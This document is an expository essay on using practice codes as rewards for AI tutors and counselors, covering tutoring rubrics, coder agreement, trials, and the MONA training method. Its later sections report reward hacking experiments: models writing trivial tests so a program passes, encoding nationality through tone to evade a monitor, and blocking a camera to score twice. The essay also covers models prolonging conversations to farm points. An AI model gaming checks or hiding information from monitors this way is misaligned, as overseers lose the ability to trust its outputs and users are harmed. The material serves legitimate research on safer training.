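- Reply A: "Your working is nice and clear. The pieces aren't the same size yet, though, so we can't add them. How many eighths make three quarters?"
- Reply B: "Is 4/12 bigger or smaller than the 3/4 you started with? See what that tells you about your answer."

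The table shows how an annotator would probably code the replies on Maurya and colleagues' eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Desired label | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the mistake | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Shows where the mistake is | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reveals the final answer | No | No | No |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the next step clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
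| Fits what the student said | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tone | Encouraging | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Sounds human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reply A gets the desired label on all eight dimensions and reply B on five. Maurya and colleagues leave the relative importance of the dimensions to future work and don't propose adding up the desired labels. A developer who used that total as the reward would train a model to write replies like A.

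Under the TutorMoments categories, the hint and guiding question in reply A count as scaffolding, and reply B's prompt to reconsider an answer counts as a push for rigor. The coder cannot tell which reply is better without knowing more about the student.

| Situation | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| The student has just met fractions with different denominators and is lost | Appropriate | Leaves out support that the student needs |
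| The student has added several such pairs correctly and has slipped | Does some of the thinking for the student | Appropriate |

A talk-moves coder would probably label both questions as pressing for accuracy, so a reward based on talk moves wouldn't distinguish the replies. Other schemes contradict each other. Wang and colleagues classify asking the student to retry as a low-quality strategy, with "Please recheck your answer" as an example, while TutorMoments counts asking students to check their own answers as rigor. Both positions are reasonable, since the same words can be dismissive or a well-judged challenge, but a model can't learn from both.

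### The assistance dilemma

The disagreement over replies A and B is an example of the assistance dilemma, a term Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven introduced in 2007. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, summarize it as a trade-off between giving a student information, which makes the work quicker and more accurate, and withholding it, which makes the student use what they already know to produce the solution and may teach them more. The tutor needs to give enough help to keep the student from floundering, but not so much that the tutor does the work.

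The same hint can help one student and reduce how much another learns. Suppose, for example, that students learn 2 units from a step they work out alone, 1 unit from a step they work out after a hint, and nothing if they stay stuck.

| Student | Chance of success alone | Chance with a hint | Expected learning alone | Expected learning with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 10% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
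| Nearly there | 80% | 95% | 1.6 | 0.95 |

The hint makes both students more likely to get the step right, but it more than triples what the lost student learns and takes away about two-fifths of what the other would have learned. If p is the chance of success alone, q the chance with a hint, and u and h the learning from an unaided and a hinted success, the tutor should give the hint only when

q × h > p × u

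A reward or penalty of one point per hint ignores p. Coders would have to estimate p for each student from the transcript, and they would also need some idea of u and h, which they can't get from a transcript.

Zhang and colleagues criticize many existing benchmarks, including Maurya and colleagues' rubric, for marking a tutor down whenever it reveals the answer. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that language models usually err toward too much help. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 only that it should use everything it knew about great tutoring, it pushed for rigor without over-scaffolding in 4.6% of the moments that called for rigor. The rate rose to 53% when they added an explanation of the trade-off to the prompt. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 21% to 83%.

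Two other schemes code the situation as well as the tutor's move. *TACT* (2026), which concerns English tutoring, first classifies the student's latest turn by type, such as an answer, a question or an acknowledgment, and marks answers as adequate or in need of repair. The tutor's next move then comes from a list of 13 strategies, and the student's turn narrows the choice but doesn't determine it. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a moment gave the tutor an opportunity for a particular move, such as reacting to a student's error. The model rates the tutor's action as effective or ineffective only if there was such an opportunity.

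This two-step design would suit a reward because a model could not earn points for reacting to errors the student hadn't made. But it doesn't fully solve the dilemma. An error gives the tutor an opportunity to react whether the student is lost or close to the right answer, so the second step still has to distinguish between those students.

### How far coders agree

Maurya and colleagues' annotators agreed well. In a pilot, four of them labeled every reply to the same eight dialogues and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.65. In the main study, pairs of annotators independently labeled 40 of the 192 conversations, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. These averages cover all eight dimensions, so agreement on some of them could still be weak.

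The annotators also didn't have to be teachers. All four held postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the researchers considered it enough that they understood middle school math and could judge replies as a potential user would. That may be fine for evaluating chatbots, but their judgments would be an odd source of expert reward, because experts are meant to catch what a user would miss, such as a pleasant reply that does the student's thinking for them.

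Experienced teachers agreed less about when to help. When several TutorMoments teachers judged the same moment, they were unanimous in 68% of cases on whether it called for scaffolding and in 63% on whether it called for rigor. These raw percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with kappa, and unanimity among three or four people is harder to reach than agreement between two. Zhang and colleagues think some of the disagreement came from teachers looking at different points within the same moment, and the rest from real differences in professional judgment. They took a majority vote and dropped the ties. The percentages measure agreement about what a moment called for, so they don't show whether two teachers would put an action in the same one of the 13 categories.

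Judge models do well on some codes and badly on others. On held-out transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 identified scaffolding with an F1 of 0.93, measured against the teachers' descriptions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For rigor, the F1 was only 0.64, mainly because the judge found just 55% of the cases that teachers had described. A reward based on this judge would fail to reward nearly half of those moves, and would probably teach the model to favor more obvious ways of challenging a student, such as asking why, over subtler ones.

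A 2025 competition had similar results for Maurya and colleagues' rubric. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the best systems predicted the human labels on four of the rubric's dimensions with F1 scores of about 0.58 to 0.72, averaged over the three possible labels. They did better than the two judges Maurya and colleagues tried in 2024, whose ratings mostly correlated negatively with the human ones.

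### Counting a good tutor's moves

For a long time, researchers looked for effective tutoring moves by coding expert tutors' sessions and counting the moves. They assumed that the frequent moves were the effective ones. According to *Learner characteristics and dialogue* (2013), most work on tutoring dialogue had made this assumption, openly or not, until recently.

Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues criticized "code-and-count" analysis in 2007, arguing that how often tutors make a move doesn't necessarily show whether it causes learning. *Tutorial Dialogue Patterns*, which Ohlsson co-wrote with Lu, Di Eugenio and others, had used this approach. It compared one expert tutor with non-experts and presented the differences as the behaviors that constitute expertise. But with only one expert, nobody can separate expertise from personal habit. If the expert told a lot of jokes, joking would look like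 a skill. Counting can also make an important move look minor because it is rare, even though one well-timed question might help a student more than 40 routine confirmations.

Ohlsson and colleagues wanted researchers to draw their codes from theories of learning and to relate them to learning directly, using multiple regression. In a simple version, the researcher fits

gain = a + b₁ × (explanations prompted) + b₂ × (hints given) + b₃ × (answers supplied) + error

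across many students. Each b estimates how much more a student gains with one extra move of that kind, when the numbers of the other moves stay the same. A very common move can then turn out to have a coefficient of zero.

Regression is better than counting moves, but it doesn't show cause and effect. Tutors give more hints to students who are struggling, and this responsiveness can make a useful hint look useless, as it can in counseling. A pretest identifies students who started out behind, but not those who got stuck during a particular session.

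Using many codes also raises the risk of false positives. If researchers tested each of Morrison and Nye's 125 dialogue acts separately against learning, at the usual 5% threshold, they would expect about six to look significant even if none had any effect. *Identifying Effective Moves in Tutoring* reports that a refined set of codes for typed tutoring in Java programming revealed links with learning gain that earlier work had not identified. Finer codes can reveal a real effect that broad codes average away, but they also mean more tests and so more false positives. A developer would therefore want to see the same link in new data before rewarding a model for the move.

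Researchers also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the theory behind the codes. In 1,438 transcripts, Morrison and Nye found subtle differences between more and less successful sessions in how the modes were arranged. But expert tutors had judged which sessions were successful, and they may prefer sessions that match their idea of good tutoring. A test of what the student can do afterwards is a better check.

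A tutor's success also doesn't prove that the tutor's moves were good. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, studied graduate students tutoring undergraduates and high school students tutoring seventh graders. None of these tutors was an expert, yet tutoring of this kind is more effective than traditional classroom teaching. Much of the benefit may come from having a person's full attention and plenty of chances to answer. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, still treated the contribution of tutors' expertise as an open question.

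### Classroom moves and test scores

The largest body of coded teaching comes from classrooms. In *The NCTE Transcripts*, Demszky and Hill (2022) released transcripts of 1,660 elementary math lessons by 317 teachers in four American school districts, along with scores from classroom observers and students' test results. They trained a language model to recognize dialogic moves, in which the teacher builds on what students contribute, and found that teachers' use of these moves correlated with better observation scores and learning outcomes.

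The link with observation scores is less surprising, since an observer who values discussion will give high scores to a lesson full of it. The link with learning outcomes is more useful, but it could arise because confident students give the teacher more ideas to build on and would do well in tests anyway. Willing clients can produce a similar link in counseling. A class of 25 also differs from one-on-one tutoring, where the tutor doesn't have to choose whose idea to take up.

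### The Tutor CoPilot trial

Wang and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a tool that gives human tutors expert-like suggestions. They worked with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach by text chat, and with a school district in the southern United States. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to get three possible replies from a language model, each following a different strategy. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another or ignore them all. The researchers based the model's instructions on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to mistakes.

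The researchers randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the tool. The final sample included 783 tutors, 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 and 4,136 sessions between March and May 2024. Each lesson had an exit ticket, a short test that students must pass before moving on. Students passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the rates were 65% with the tool and 56% without it.

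Many tutors rarely used the button. According to *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, they pressed it at least once in about 29% of the sessions where they had it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, roughly the 4-point average gain divided by 0.29. This calculation assumes that having the button made no difference unless the tutor pressed it.

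The researchers then used automatic classifiers to code the tutors' messages for seven moves. They had decided in advance which moves were high quality and which were low quality, based on earlier research.

| Move | Quality | Share of tutor messages | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the student to explain | High | 3% | 0.89 |
| Ask a question to guide thinking | High | 4% | 0.90 |
| Affirm a correct attempt | High | 13% | 0.65 |
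| Ask the student to retry | Low | 1% | 0.73 |
| Provide the answer or explanation | Low | 6% | 0.76 |
| Provide a solution strategy | Low | 13% | 0.76 |
| Encourage in a generic way | Low | 12% | 0.81 |

Tutors with the tool prompted students to explain about 10% more often, while control tutors gave about 10% more generic encouragement. Both differences remained in every version of the analysis. Wang and colleagues suggest that better strategies may explain why students learned more.

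The extra prompts to explain probably don't account for the whole 4-point gain, because there were so few of them. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and 3% of those, fewer than two, were prompts to explain. A 10% increase therefore adds one prompt in about every six sessions. The gain amounts to one more passed exit ticket in every 25 sessions, so roughly one in four of the extra prompts would have had to turn a fail into a pass to produce all of it.

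Some of the gain probably came from changes that the seven codes don't record. A clear explanation and a muddled one get the same code, and in interviews tutors praised the tool for its well-phrased explanations and for breaking down difficult concepts. The trial's scheme counts giving an explanation or a solution strategy as low quality. Training a model on those codes might therefore discourage part of what made the tool useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that giving away an answer can be good teaching, for instance if the tutor then asks the student why it's correct, but they did not see FEV's tutors do this.

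Wang and colleagues say that the trial measured the effect of offering the tool, not the effect of any single move. To test a move, researchers would have to vary the tool's suggestions. For example, they could randomly assign tutors to two groups and have the tool suggest asking students for explanations in one group and giving hints in the other. Wang and colleagues point out that the tool would make such experiments possible.

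Students' ratings did not reflect the improvement. On a five-point scale, control sessions averaged 4.77, and having the tool changed that by less than 0.01. Ratings of the tutors also barely changed. The ratings were already close to the maximum, and students often changed tutors, so a small difference would have been hard to detect. Still, a model trained on these ratings would have had almost nothing to learn from, even though more students were passing.

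An exit ticket measures only what a student can do at the end of a lesson. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the end-of-year math test. That isn't strong evidence against a lasting benefit, because the study lasted about two months and students moved between tutors with and without the tool. They used the link between exit tickets and later test scores to estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that passing more exit tickets would cause the later improvement.

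### Recent trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors also have difficulty isolating the effect of single moves. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory randomized trial of LearnLM, Google's model for education, on a math platform in British classrooms. The researchers told the model to tutor in a short, Socratic style, ask one question at a time and address the misconception the platform had diagnosed. The title gives their conclusion, but even a clear success wouldn't show which of those instructions had helped, or whether the diagnosis mattered more than any of them.

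The high school experiment that Knowledge at Wharton described comes closer to testing how much a tutor should tell. The unrestricted and teacher-guided assistants both used GPT-4, so the model's general ability can't explain why the guided one did less harm. The result supports guided help over unrestricted answers, but the experiment tested the teachers' instructions together, so it doesn't show how much a single hint helps.

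Strong evidence shows that tutoring as a whole improves achievement. SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford, cites meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations. Those results come mainly from programs led by people, and SCALE concludes that we can't assume AI tutors have the same effect just because they also respond one-to-one. The same caution applies to individual moves, since a model that copies how human tutors phrase their questions won't necessarily produce the same gains in learning.

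### Whose practice sets the standard

Ordinary tutors are a poor choice of expert for developers who want expert codes. Macina, Kapur and Sachan, who train a tutor by reinforcement learning, calculate that roughly 29% of the human tutors' moves in TutorMoments were telling answers or co-solving. Zhang and colleagues put explaining, modeling and co-solving at 17.7%, so supplying answers, steps or corrections presumably makes up the other 11%. Macina and colleagues conclude that a model has to depart from this pattern to tutor well.

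The 17.7% figure comes from tutors who were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study program. The moments were not typical of their sessions, because the teachers who chose them had instructions to flag ineffective tutoring. The figure also includes explaining a concept to a student who may have needed it. Zhang and colleagues describe the tutors as a point of reference, not a gold standard. On the benchmark's own measures, the tutors scaffolded appropriately in 46% of the moments that called for it and pushed for rigor appropriately in 18%.

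Copying expert tutors doesn't show which moves help students learn either. Cade found that experts spend much of their time lecturing, so a reward based on how often they use each move would encourage a model to lecture, which models already do too much under most rubrics for AI tutors. The experts may have known when a lecture would help, or they may have succeeded despite lecturing, and move counts can't distinguish these possibilities.

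Expert tutors can even score below a model on parts of a tutoring rubric. In Maurya and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-405B recognized the student's mistake in 94% of its replies, compared with 76% for expert human tutors, and gave correct, relevant guidance in 77%, compared with 67%. Annotators also rated the model's replies as slightly more human-like than the experts'. The experts were better at not giving away the answer and were far more encouraging. The model may have been better at writing a single reply, but a rubric that gives credit for an explicit diagnosis, guidance and a next step in every reply may also favor thorough replies over short ones. An expert may keep a reply short on purpose, to see what the student does next.

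The remaining standard is teachers' considered judgments about particular moments, which TutorMoments uses. These judgments take the student's situation into account, but a developer who uses them still has to decide how often the model should make each move. After Zhang and colleagues explained the trade-off to the models, most models asked students to justify their answers 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. Teachers had judged that the human tutors pushed for rigor too seldom, but that doesn't show that five times as often is right. Zhang and colleagues have not yet examined whether tutors who score well on their measures improve real students' learning.

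## How a score for one turn can carry judgement about later effects

Experienced counselors and teachers often expect a turn to have benefits later. If they include that expectation in the turn's score, a model can learn farsighted behavior from training that optimizes each turn's score separately. Farquhar and colleagues based a training method on this idea, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which removes the incentive for some kinds of reward hacking but not others.

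### From the ordinary objective to MONA

Suppose s is the conversation so far, a is a possible next turn and r(s, a) is that turn's own reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the turn with the highest r(s, a) plus expected later rewards, while myopic training considers r(s, a) alone. Farquhar and colleagues start from the myopic objective and add an approval term, so that training favors the turn with the highest value of

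immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the turn improves the prospects for the rest of the conversation. The overseer makes this estimate before seeing how the conversation continues.

For example, a counselor model might either ask a client what drinking has done to his marriage or make a pleasant remark about his weekend. The question makes him uncomfortable, so it gets an immediate reward of −0.1, while the remark gets 0.2. Myopic training without approval would teach the model to make the remark. But a supervisor expects the question to bring out the client's reasons for changing, and gives the question an approval score of 0.5 and the remark 0. Adding approval to the immediate reward gives the question 0.4 and the remark 0.2, so training now favors the question, although it still considers only one turn.

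Ordinary reinforcement learning could also discover the question, along with any other tactic that raised later rewards. Under MONA, a tactic earns no approval unless the supervisor expects it to help. But this also means the model won't learn good moves that experts fail to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce it.

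A developer can use a practice code as the whole reward, without a separate term for later effects, as long as the people who wrote the coding scheme had those effects in mind.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In each, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and varied only whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

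In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program then earned points for passing the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by a poor program that passed them. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with tests the model hadn't written.

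In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then decided accordingly. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

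The last setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then scored twice, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task reliably. A longer horizon also made camera-blocking more likely, but even with a lot of noise, there was at least one horizon at which the agent did the task properly.

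The Camera Dropbox experiment calculated approval exactly, whereas a dialogue model would usually get it from a judge model trained to imitate experts. In the original results for agents controlled by a neural network, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, and MONA with exact approval led to the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the same grid. Heath replaced the exact approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and one predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best run had no hacking but produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

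Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the new runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn a hack.

### Approval must not depend on what happened next

Basing the approval on what a turn leads to can bring the hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. Instead of having a language model rate the rewritten application, they gave it to a frozen model, one whose training had stopped, and used the quality of that model's loan decision as the approval. The model in training then learned to write summaries whose tone signalled nationality to the frozen model.

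A developer would run the same risk by having a simulated client and a frozen counselor model finish the conversation, then using the result to score the counselor's turn. The model being trained could learn to produce whatever replies led to high scores in the simulation, whether or not an expert would think they made sense.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the turn would help if the overseer took over from there. In the next, the overseer predicts how useful the turn will be if the model carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. The next two options are to hand the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, and to simulate the rest of the task. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task,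 observes the real result and rewards the model for it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Practice codes are relatively safe because coders judge a turn against good practice without seeing its outcome. A developer could still use outcomes from past human sessions to decide how many points each code is worth, since the model can't influence those sessions. But repeatedly adjusting the points to match the outcomes of the model's own conversations would gradually reward whatever the model had done to produce those outcomes.

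### The limit to single turns

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps work together to earn a reward that no single step would earn alone. For example, a counselor might spend five turns making a client dependent, then collect praise for supporting him. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a reply that sounds empathic but means little. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that just contained the expected answers to its tests.

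Myopic training also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current turn. It removes only the incentive for multi-turn manipulation that reinforcement learning would add, so a model could still manipulate people over many turns if it had learned to do so elsewhere, such as from its pretraining text.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They were concerned about future systems whose strategies nobody could follow. In counseling and tutoring, a more ordinary reason to use approval is that outcomes arrive late and cost a lot to measure.

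### Trainers who judge with the future in mind

The idea that a person's immediate feedback can already account for an action's later effects is older than MONA. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a system that learns from a trainer who watches it and signals approval or disapproval. They reasoned that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before responding, so the response directly labels how good the action was. TAMER therefore learns to predict the trainer's response to each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted response. It doesn't add up future approval, because that would count later effects twice. People without technical training used it to teach agents to play Tetris and to drive a simulated car up a steep hill.

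Human trainers also adjust their feedback to how well the learner has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly while avoiding certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The median rating for the first step was 24 if the dog had behaved badly before, which made the step an improvement. It was −23.5 if the dog had behaved passably and −18 if it had behaved well, which made the step a disappointment.

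MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that this feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual throughout. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the learner's normal behavior. COACH treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of this difference. One of the COACH researchers used it to teach a robot five behaviors in under two minutes each, while the robot learned only the simpler ones with TAMER.

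Using TAMER, the researchers taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off. TAMER had treated the drop in rewards as evidence that staying was worth less than before, although the trainer had meant to approve.

Coder drift could cause the same confusion in a dialogue model if coders got used to good reflections and began to give them fewer points. Written definitions in a scheme such as the MITI help prevent this drift, and so would a fixed comparison, such as what an expert would have said at that point.

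### How far a model can fall below the expert

We can define the advantage of a turn relative to an expert instead of the model being trained. Let h be the conversation so far. Q(h, a) is the expected long-run result if the model says a and the expert then takes over. V(h) is the expected long-run result if the expert takes the present turn as well. The advantage, Q(h, a) − V(h), measures how much better the turn is in the long run than the expert's usual choice.

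Suppose a student would have a 60% chance of passing next week's test with an expert tutor. If asking a question raised that chance to 65%, its advantage would be 0.05, and if supplying the answer lowered it to 45%, the advantage would be −0.15. The expert's own choices have an average advantage of zero, so after any dialogue history, at least one possible next turn has an advantage of zero or more.

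If a code score is within ε of the advantage for every possible turn in every history, and the model always picks the turn with the highest score, then the turn it picks can be at most 2ε worse than the expert's choice. The worst case occurs when the coder scores the expert's choice too low by ε and a worse turn too high by ε.

To see how this adds up over T turns, imagine that the model conducts the start of the conversation and the expert finishes it. If the model takes over one more turn from the expert, the expected result falls by at most 2ε, because the expert still handles everything afterwards. After T such steps, the model conducts the whole conversation, so

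model's expected result ≥ expert's expected result − 2εT

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the scores are perfect (ε is 0), the model does at least as well as the expert. The model may do better, because experts can often recognize a better reply than they would have thought of themselves.

The guarantee weakens quickly once the scores contain errors. In a 40-turn tutoring session with scores accurate to within one percentage point, the possible loss, 2εT, is 2 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points. A student with a 90% chance of passing with the expert could have only a 10% chance with the model. Keeping the possible loss to 5 points would require scores accurate to within about 0.06 points, and no coder can judge a single turn that finely.

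This is a worst case, which assumes the coder makes the most harmful possible error on every turn. Real errors would often be harmless or cancel out, so the actual loss would probably be much smaller. The model also only compares replies to the same history, so a coder who is equally generous or harsh throughout a conversation doesn't change which reply the model chooses. But researchers haven't measured ε for the MITI or any tutoring scheme, and they can't work it out from the weak correlations between coded moves and outcomes, because those correlations average over whole sessions.

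#### Conversations an expert would never have produced

The assumption's hardest requirement is that scores be accurate for every conversation history. Coders learn from sessions led by people, many trained in the method. A model can produce conversations that no trained person would. It might lecture a client three times, apologize each time, and then ask a question he has already answered twice. An expert scoring the next turn may never have had to rescue such a conversation, and the manual won't cover it.

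These errors can compound, because one poor turn leads to an unfamiliar situation where the scores are less accurate, which leads to more poor turns. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting the model's own conversations and asking experts to score several possible replies at the points where it went wrong. The developer would have to repeat this as the model changed, because a model that stopped lecturing might start making a different mistake that the experts hadn't seen.

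The definition of advantage also assumes that an expert takes over after the turn. Suppose a client mentions his brother's death, and the model asks about it. The question could be excellent if an expert handles the answer. But if the model responds to his grief by asking about his weekly alcohol intake, he would have been better off if it hadn't asked about the death. Accurate scores on the following turns would teach the model to respond well, but a developer can't assume that those scores are accurate.

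Coders could instead predict the value of the question given how the model is likely to continue, which is the second option Farquhar and colleagues describe. That would discourage the model from raising topics it handles badly. But the coders would need to know how the model usually responds, and their scores would go out of date as it improved.

### Why fixed points for each move fail

The simplest reward gives each code a fixed number of points. Fixed points can't match the advantage when a move's value depends on the situation. The table gives hypothetical chances that a student will solve a similar problem alone next week after each of three tutoring moves.

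| Move | Early on | After three failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the student to work out the next step | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Give a hint | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tell the student the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Early on, prompting is the best move, worth twice as much as telling. After three failures, the student is stuck and needs a hint. A scheme that always ranks prompting first loses 0.3 at that point, because a hint is worth 0.5 and a prompt is worth 0.2. Always ranking hints first avoids this loss but loses 0.2 early on, so no fixed ranking is right in both situations.

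If four out of five tutoring moments are early ones, prompting averages 0.52 and hinting 0.42. A developer who set the points from these averages would mistakenly rank prompting first, and more data would only make that ranking look more certain. The mistake would hurt the students who were already struggling most.

The error is also too large for the bound to give much protection. Prompting is 0.2 better than a hint in the first situation and 0.3 worse in the second. Any fixed difference in points between the two moves must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the situations, which makes ε at least 0.125. Over four turns, 2εT would be at least 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

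The same difficulty arises when a counselor asks a client for a change plan, because any fixed score for that request will be too low for clients who are ready to make one or too high for those who aren't.

### Turn scores can still reward long-term scheming

When a model gets a score for every turn, the developer still has to choose whether each score counts only toward its own turn or also toward earlier ones. Training is myopic only in the first case. If training adds up the scores over a dialogue, the model can raise its total by keeping the client in whatever situation makes high scores easiest to get.

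Suppose a reflection earns 1 point, and helping the client settle on a plan earns 3 points and ends the conversation. A counselor who reflects the client's distress once and then moves to a plan gets 4 points in two turns. A counselor who reflects distress ten times gets 10. The best total in ten turns is 12, from nine reflections followed by the plan. A model trained on the sum would learn to keep the client talking about his distress, even though the coder values the plan three times as highly as a reflection.

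Discounting later rewards prevents needless delay only if the discount is steep. When the client is ready to plan, moving to the plan scores 3 points now, while one more reflection followed by the plan scores 1 + 3γ, where γ is the discount factor. Delaying scores higher whenever γ is greater than 2/3. With γ at 0, only the current turn counts, so the model moves to the plan for 3 points rather than reflecting for 1.

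#### Positive circuits

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested what happens when an agent is trained to maximize the total approval people give it. They first noted that trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so overall, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. If reaching the goal ends the task, and a learner can repeat a cycle of actions that earns more reward than punishment, it gets more total reward by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

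In the simulated car task, agents learned from 19 models of trainers' feedback, with different values of γ. When γ was 1, so that all later feedback counted fully, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible. When γ was 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 earned more predicted approval with γ at 1 than at 0. The trainers had taught a myopic agent, which may have made their feedback unsuitable for other values of γ.

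To check this, a second experiment had 42 people each train a simulated robot to cross a grid, with γ fixed in advance at one of five values. Success again fell as γ rose. After training, 35 of the 42 models of feedback contained at least one cycle with a net positive reward. The tasks were much simpler than counseling, but a coder who gives a point for every good reflection creates the same kind of cycle.

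Knox and Stone (2014) later reduced the problem by making the task continue after the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off future rewards. A developer could similarly count points across a series of clients. The two-turn conversation above earns 2 points per turn and the ten reflections earn 1 each, so a model that could start with a new client immediately would score higher by reaching the plan. It would also have an incentive to end conversations with slow clients early.

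Summing scores can also cause problems when training current language models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models to solve math problems using another model's score for each step. Early steps that only discussed how to approach the problem tended to get high scores. When training added up the scores, the models learned to produce these steps without solving the problem. The researchers instead judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which made training much more stable. Models still sometimes exploited the scoring in other ways, such as by answering in a single step.

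Judging a conversation by its worst turn would remove the benefit of adding extra reflections, but it wouldn't reward the plan in the counseling example, where both conversations have a lowest score of 1. The rule would still credit early turns with the effects of later ones, so the model could gain by steering the client away from topics that are hard to handle well.

#### When adding scores is harmless

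The problem would disappear if the scores were exact advantages. By the earlier handover argument, the model's advantages over the expert add up to the difference between their expected results. An expert would have moved to the plan by the second turn, so each further reflection would have a negative advantage, and the model would lose points by delaying.

Advantages over the model's own usual behavior have a similar property. They average zero over the turns the model would normally choose, so future scores add nothing on average as long as it keeps behaving that way. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this to prove that a version of COACH that also applies feedback to earlier actions still settles on a stable policy.

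A coder using practice codes records that a reflection occurred, not whether it improved on what an expert would have done. Generous scores, which are harmless under myopic training, give the model a reason to prolong the conversation if training adds up scores across turns. Myopic training removes this reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the conversation will move on. If a coder always gives a reflection more points than a request for a plan, a myopic model will still reflect ten times in a row, because a reflection scores higher on every turn. To prevent that, the coder has to score the tenth reflection lower than the first.

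### Teaching the score about timing

The most direct solution is to show coders the whole conversation up to the turn and ask how good the turn is at that point. A coder who has seen a student fail three times can score a hint above a prompt, and one who has read nine reflections from a counselor can mark down the tenth. Coders should still score the turn before they see the client's reply. Knowing the client's earlier reactions matters less, because a client who is already pleased should raise the scores of all the possible next turns together.

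Such judgments take longer than labeling a sentence, and coders will probably agree on them less, just as the teachers in TutorMoments agreed less about when to help. A judge model could read long conversations cheaply, but it would need enough expert examples of late and unusual moments to learn what the experts were responding to.

Developers could instead write timing into the codes. For example, a scheme could have one code for prompting a student who has failed fewer than three times and another for prompting a student who has failed three or more times. Giving the two codes different points would remove the 0.3 loss in the tutoring example. Coders can count failures reliably, so they would probably agree more than they would when judging a move's general value. Another timing rule is support fading, in which a tutor gives less help as the student improves. It is part of the training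 of a tutor model called EDUARDO.

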